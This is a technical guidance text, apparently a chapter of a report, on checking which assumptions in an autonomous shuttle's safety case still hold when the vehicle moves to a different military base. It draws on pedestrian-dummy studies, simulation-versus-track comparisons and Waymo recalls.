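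Many countries, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, recognise approvals granted under the United Nations rules. The United States and China do not belong to the agreement behind those rules, so a vehicle approved in Germany would still have to meet American or Chinese rules to be approved in either country.

None of these systems treats passing closed-course tests as enough for driving in mixed traffic without a driver. The US federal government comes closest to requiring no evidence in advance, because it relies on manufacturers to certify their vehicles and on recalls when something goes wrong. A base can't assume the federal government has vetted a driverless car before it arrives, so the commander should ask for the developer's safety case even when no civil regulator has.

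## Finding what is still unverified when conditions differ

A safety case covers one vehicle in one place, and its writers may have left out assumptions that seemed too obvious to mention. If every test took place on dry pavement, nobody had a reason to list dry pavement as a condition. When the vehicle moves to a base with gravel roads, part of the argument no longer holds, although none of the documents has changed.

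### Marking each condition

A team can look for these gaps before the vehicle moves:

1. List every condition that the safety case assumes. Start with the approved operating conditions, then go through the test log and ask what was the same in every run.
2. Next to each condition, write what the new site has. Ask the people who use its roads every day, such as gate guards, drivers and range staff.
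3. Give each condition one of the four marks below.
4. Check the conditions in pairs, because two minor changes can be dangerous together.

| Mark | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Tested | The same vehicle and software passed tests in conditions at least as hard as those at the new site |
| Untested but detectable | Nobody has tested normal driving in this condition, but tests show that the vehicle notices it and responds safely |
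| Untested and undetectable | The vehicle would probably carry on as if nothing had changed |
| Prohibited | The vehicle may not operate in this condition, and a device or a named person enforces the ban |

The second mark is the easiest to give by mistake, because detecting a condition doesn't help unless the vehicle also responds safely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software could detect standing water on such roads and slow down without stopping, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Floodwater swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April.

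A team can check that the list is complete by following the steps that lead to an injury. Gray, Karlsen and colleagues did this for the US Army in 2012 in *Challenges to Autonomous Navigation in Complex Urban Terrain*. They asked how often the vehicle meets pedestrians, whether it detects, plans around and avoids them, whether a supervisor steps in, whether the pedestrians get out of the way, and how badly a collision would hurt them. The same driving software can therefore have a different hazard rating on another mission or at another site.

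The same shuttle, with the same software and safety driver, can be riskier at a different base. With all its safeguards, the base shuttle from the section on hazards had 0.0008 expected collisions in 8,000 km, which made the risk Serious. That number assumed that someone was in the way for one dangerous error in 500. If a second base has more people on its roads, and someone is in the way for one dangerous error in 50, the expected number rises to 0.008 and the risk becomes High.

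### Moving a shuttle to a second base

Suppose the first base approved a shuttle for daytime use on dry paved roads at up to 24 km/h, with a safety driver aboard. The second base has some gravel roads and frequent rain. Troops there run in formation before dawn, tracked vehicles share the roads, and one unit jams satellite navigation during exercises.

| Condition | First base | Second base | Mark |
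|---|---|---|---|
| Software, sensors and load | Tested version | The same, checked on arrival | Tested |
| Surface | Dry pavement | Gravel on part of the route | Untested and undetectable |
| Falling rain | None | Frequent | Untested but detectable: the shuttle stopped safely when the team sprayed it with a hose |
| Wet road after the rain | None | Frequent | Untested and undetectable |
| Light | Day | Trips wanted before dawn | Prohibited: a clock blocks automated driving until after sunrise |
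| People in the road | One or two, walking | Forty, running in formation | Untested and undetectable |
| Other vehicles | Cars and trucks | Tracked vehicles too | Untested and undetectable |
| Satellite signal | Reliable | Sometimes jammed | Untested but detectable: the shuttle stopped safely when the team disconnected its aerial |
| False satellite signal | None | Possible in exercises | Untested and undetectable |

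Gravel is undetectable in this example because the shuttle cannot measure its grip until it brakes. On pavement, its automatic brake stops it from 24 km/h in about 8 m. If gravel reduces the deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s², the shuttle needs 11 m to stop on level ground and 14 m on a 10% descent. Slowing to about 20 km/h on level ground and 17 km/h on the descent would restore the 8 m stopping distance, but the team first has to measure the deceleration on that gravel.

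Operating the shuttle only in daylight avoids darkness, but formations of runners may still be on the road after sunrise. The shuttle's tests used single dummies moving at walking pace. If a formation has ten ranks 1.5 m apart and runs at 2.7 m/s, the last rank reaches the shuttle's lane five seconds after the first. A straggler 20 m behind the last rank arrives more than seven seconds later. If the shuttle moves off as soon as the group has passed, it could drive into the straggler's path.

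A tracked vehicle can turn on the spot, which swings its rear into the next lane. Software that expects every vehicle to follow a curve would mispredict this movement. Tracks can also drag mud and stones onto the pavement, so a stretch of road that the team marked "tested" may be in a different condition within hours.

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal. The receiver reports the loss, and a developer may have designed the shuttle to keep driving, estimating its position by counting wheel turns and matching its surroundings to the map. If the wheel count is wrong by 2%, the estimated position is 4 m out after 200 m, more than the width of a lane. Both backups are weakest on gravel, where the wheels may slip and there may be no kerbs or buildings to match. This shuttle should therefore stop when it loses the signal.

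A false satellite signal is worse than a lost one because the receiver reports a wrong position as valid. A boundary monitor with its own satellite receiver protects against a fault in the main receiver, but a false signal would give both receivers a wrong position at the same time. Disconnecting the aerial cannot reproduce this failure because it only removes the signal.

The first permission at the second base would therefore cover little beyond what the shuttle has already shown it can do. It could run by day on clean, dry pavement, on routes that the formations and tracked vehicles don't use, and only when no exercise is under way. Each remaining row becomes a test to run, starting with the conditions that arise most often and could do the most harm.

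### How each kind of change breaks a result

New surroundings remove the cues that the software used, such as the lane markings, kerbs and detailed map of a city street. Major General Glenn Dean, who then ran the Army's programmes for ground combat vehicles, said after an assessment of off-road software in 2024 that "industry is nowhere near where people think". Military Times reported him as saying that even those evaluations used trails and unimproved roads.

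Developers give more favourable accounts. Overland AI (2026) announced in April that four of its vehicles had spent a month on exercise with an airborne brigade at Fort Polk, Louisiana, covering distances of more than 10 km by day and night and roughly halving the time needed to distribute supplies. The technology may well have improved since Dean's assessment. But the company gives no total distance and no count of interventions or stuck vehicles, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

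The software predicts what people will do next, but their behaviour can change even if the roads look the same. People at the first base may have learned to give the shuttle room, as people at Culham may have done, but new recruits follow their sergeant's orders and may run straight across its path. In combat, adversaries may deliberately move in ways that are hard to predict, as Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University said in the 2022 Military Times report on robotic combat vehicles.

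A new vehicle platform responds differently to the same commands. In October 2026, BAE Systems showed a driverless version of an armoured personnel carrier, with driving software from Forterra, the company that built the Fort Bragg shuttles. A car slows down for a turn, but a heavy tracked vehicle applies power, because one track runs backwards while it pivots. "And autonomous software didn't realize that," BAE's Bill Sheehy said in Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV* (2026). The developers found this early in development, as they should. The vehicle was not yet fully autonomous, and BAE planned a first demonstration for February 2027. A driving system's record on wheeled vehicles therefore cannot be evidence for how it steers a tracked one.

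Smaller differences between vehicles matter too. Mounting the same lidar on a taller roof can enlarge the area beside the bodywork where the vehicle can't detect a child.

Developers can change the software without intending to change how the vehicle drives. For example, they sometimes compress a neural network so that it will run on the vehicle's own computer, by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its connections. Engineers interviewed by Song and colleagues described repeating the simulation tests after compression. Results from the full-size network are for a different program, so the team should check which version each test record came from.

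Communications depend on the site as well as the equipment. A remote supervisor at the second base may have a slower connection, and every extra half-second of delay adds 3.3 m to the stopping distance at 24 km/h. The many military radios in use during an exercise could also disrupt the signal on the day when the roads are busiest.

When the safety driver is removed, the vehicle loses someone who can brake and who may also wipe mud off a camera, tell passengers to sit down, smell burning or wave a hesitant pedestrian across. Apart from braking, none of these counts as an intervention, so the log may not show that the vehicle needed them. Before removing the driver, the team should have an observer ride along for several days and write down everything the driver does.

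### Dummies and real people

A dummy is a good substitute for a person only if the vehicle reacts to both in the same way. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how much clothing matters. At night, they drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing, varying its clothes and the street lighting. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru hit it in only 2% of its runs, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%.

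The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a mannequin in black clothes with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. These strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, but they may have broken up the outline that the software uses to detect one. Troops who run before dawn often wear reflective belts so that drivers will see them.

The test covered driver-assistance braking that relied on cameras, with radar in two of the cars. An automated driving system with lidar might do much better. Kidd and Spivey also did not test the fluorescent vests that road workers wear. The result is still a good reason to test with a dummy dressed in the base's own running kit. Kidd and Spivey warn that the standard mannequin may encourage developers to design for the mannequin.

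Another weakness is that dummies don't move like people. Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictive automated driving systems*, tested a research car at a French proving ground, where it scored full marks on the runs that resembled European safety-rating tests. But the dummies moved stiffly in straight lines, one at a time and against an empty background, and never reacted to the car, which made them easier to detect and predict than people on a busy street. Dummy tests can also make a vehicle look more dangerous than it is, because a real pedestrian might jump clear.

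The US Army met the same limitation in November 2011, when it tested a large driverless vehicle in a mock town at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. Gray and colleagues report 109 runs covering 98.2 km in total. Winches pulled the mannequins used in the test, so they could move only in straight lines. Remote human drivers completed the same course 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the software. If a commander had later required the software to match their speed, the vehicle would have been operating outside the tested conditions, even in the same town.

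From 2026, Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, is adding one variation at a time, such as a cluttered background, to make its pedestrian tests more realistic, but real crashes combine several. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined 79 fatal Swedish crashes in which a car hit a pedestrian crossing its path, and found that 57% happened at night, dusk or dawn.

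Results on real roads are also weaker than a good test score suggests. Automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). But research that Kidd and Spivey cite found no such benefit at night on unlit roads, where pedestrians are most likely to be killed. A base that wants to run a shuttle in the dark should therefore give little weight to daylight tests.

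### Simulation and the track

A simulator that is easier than the track gives the team false confidence, and one that is harsher makes engineers waste time on faults that don't exist. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is old but still offers one of the clearest comparisons between simulator and track. In its scenario, a car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of this scenario, then staged seven of them with a dummy on a Californian track.

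| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, including marginal cases | 15 | 1 |

The simulator was good at finding dangerous cases to stage but less reliable as proof of safety. In the one unsafe run it missed, the car's centre came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation. Repeats of another case gave closest distances from about 3 m to 14 m. Possible causes included positioning errors, differences in the sensor data and the timing of the dummy, which someone triggered by hand. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate reliably how often the simulator would miss an unsafe run.

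Newer research hasn't settled whether simulator results predict results on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor or perception results, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported pass/fail results or how often the system disengaged. There can therefore be good evidence that a simulator's images look real but no evidence that a vehicle that passes a test in it will also pass on the road.

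Combining real and virtual elements in tests may be a partial remedy. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two driving systems on a small indoor vehicle and on its digital copy. Pure simulation simplified the vehicle's movement and sensing. The combined tests had more realistic sensing and were no less safe. The vehicle was a scale model, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it would work for a loaded army truck.

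How simulated pedestrians behave matters as much as how realistic the images look. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) replaced a simulator's scripted pedestrians with ones that, like real people, were more willing to cross when the car would take longer to reach them. The car then braked hard less often. The scripted pedestrians had made this car's driving look rougher than it would probably be among real people, but they could just as easily hide a danger in another vehicle's driving.

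### One site and another

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains that developers still expand city by city because road layouts, traffic rules and driving habits differ. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measured the effect of such differences by training a driving system only on recordings from Boston, then testing it on recordings from three districts of Singapore. It scored the system by the share of its planned paths that would have led to a collision.

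| Test location | Collision score | After the system adjusted itself |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.01% | – |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| One-North, Singapore | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The score rose at least tenfold, though the Boston figure is so small that the exact ratio means little. The system was also planning from recordings, so the test could not show how it would have recovered from its mistakes. The differences within Singapore are more relevant to a base. Scores in two of the city's districts differed by a factor of five, so a good result in one part of a base may not hold in another.

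The design of the system also affects how well it performs in a new place. *RoCA* (2025) added a module to another Boston-trained system. With no further training, the modified system had a collision score of 0.211% in Singapore, less than half the score without the module.

Even the score at the home site can be too high. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) argues that scores are inflated when the training and test recordings come from the same places. A shuttle tested on the streets where its developer collected the training data has a similar advantage. The team should therefore keep at least one route out of the developer's data until the final tests.

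### Failures that appeared after millions of miles

A flooded road in San Antonio was a new problem for Waymo, despite its long record of driverless operation. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports both the recall of 3,791 vehicles and the company's 170 million miles without a driver. Waymo was still developing a full remedy in May.

Other faults followed the same pattern. Waymo issued another recall after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into motorway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed motorway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

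These recalls are consistent with Waymo's low crash rate, described in the section on test records. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still mishandle a situation that rarely arises on its usual routes. Such a situation may be routine on a base. Gate sentries direct traffic by hand every day, and a soldier posted as a road guard may step out and hold up a palm to stop traffic for a running formation. A base should stage both situations on a closed course, however many miles the vehicle has driven elsewhere.

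### Remedies and where they fail

The most convenient remedy is a monitor that stops the vehicle when conditions fall outside the approved set, although the vehicle needs somewhere safe to stop. The monitor works well for conditions that a simple instrument can measure, such as rain, light or a lost satellite signal. It fails when the vehicle has no sensor for the condition, such as grip on gravel, or when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. As with the radio stop, staff who tire of needless stops may loosen its settings.

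Some developers also let the software adjust itself to a new place as it drives. In the Singapore tests, this removed less than half of the increase in the collision score (between 8% and 46%). Software that keeps adjusting itself is also no longer exactly the version the team tested, so a base should not allow it without a way to freeze and record each version.

Retesting after a change is essential but can miss what the change failed to fix. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and said the corrected version had been fully in place by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the correction, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

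A retest that repeats only the conditions of the original failure is likely to be too narrow. If a shuttle drives past a road guard, the developer might fix the software only for that exact scene. In addition to the usual repeat runs after a software change, the team should then run tests that vary the guard's position, gesture, clothing and distance.

Local trials can reveal conditions that nobody thought to list, such as a parade or a flock of geese on the route. But a June trial will not test the vehicle on dark December mornings, and a few weeks without incident are weak evidence of safety even if conditions stay the same. The trial also exposes residents to a vehicle whose local faults are still unknown, so all the safeguards from the first base should be back in place when it starts. The team can learn something beforehand by running the software in shadow mode, as at Fort Bragg.

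Narrowing a vehicle's permissions is usually the best first step because it doesn't require the software to improve. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on the day of the San Antonio flood, long before it had a full remedy. Track results can provide such limits, as Rampilla and colleagues' results did in Ohio. On the second base, a map limit could keep the shuttle off the gravel from its first day there.

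A limit on operating conditions works only if someone can enforce it. A rule against driving on wet roads requires someone to inspect the route after rain and have the authority to stop the service. A rule against driving near formations requires each unit to report its running routes, and a unit that changes its plans at 5 a.m. may not tell the transport office. If the team cannot enforce a limit, it should mark the condition as untested and undetectable instead of prohibited.

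Narrow limits can also exclude the trips people need most. If the second base wants the shuttle mainly to take trainees to early physical training, a daytime-only permission would rule out those trips. The commander should then keep using human drivers for them until the team has tested the shuttle before dawn, in the rain and around running troops. If the commander relaxed the limit because the shuttle was idle, its first real test in those conditions would be on a road full of soldiers.
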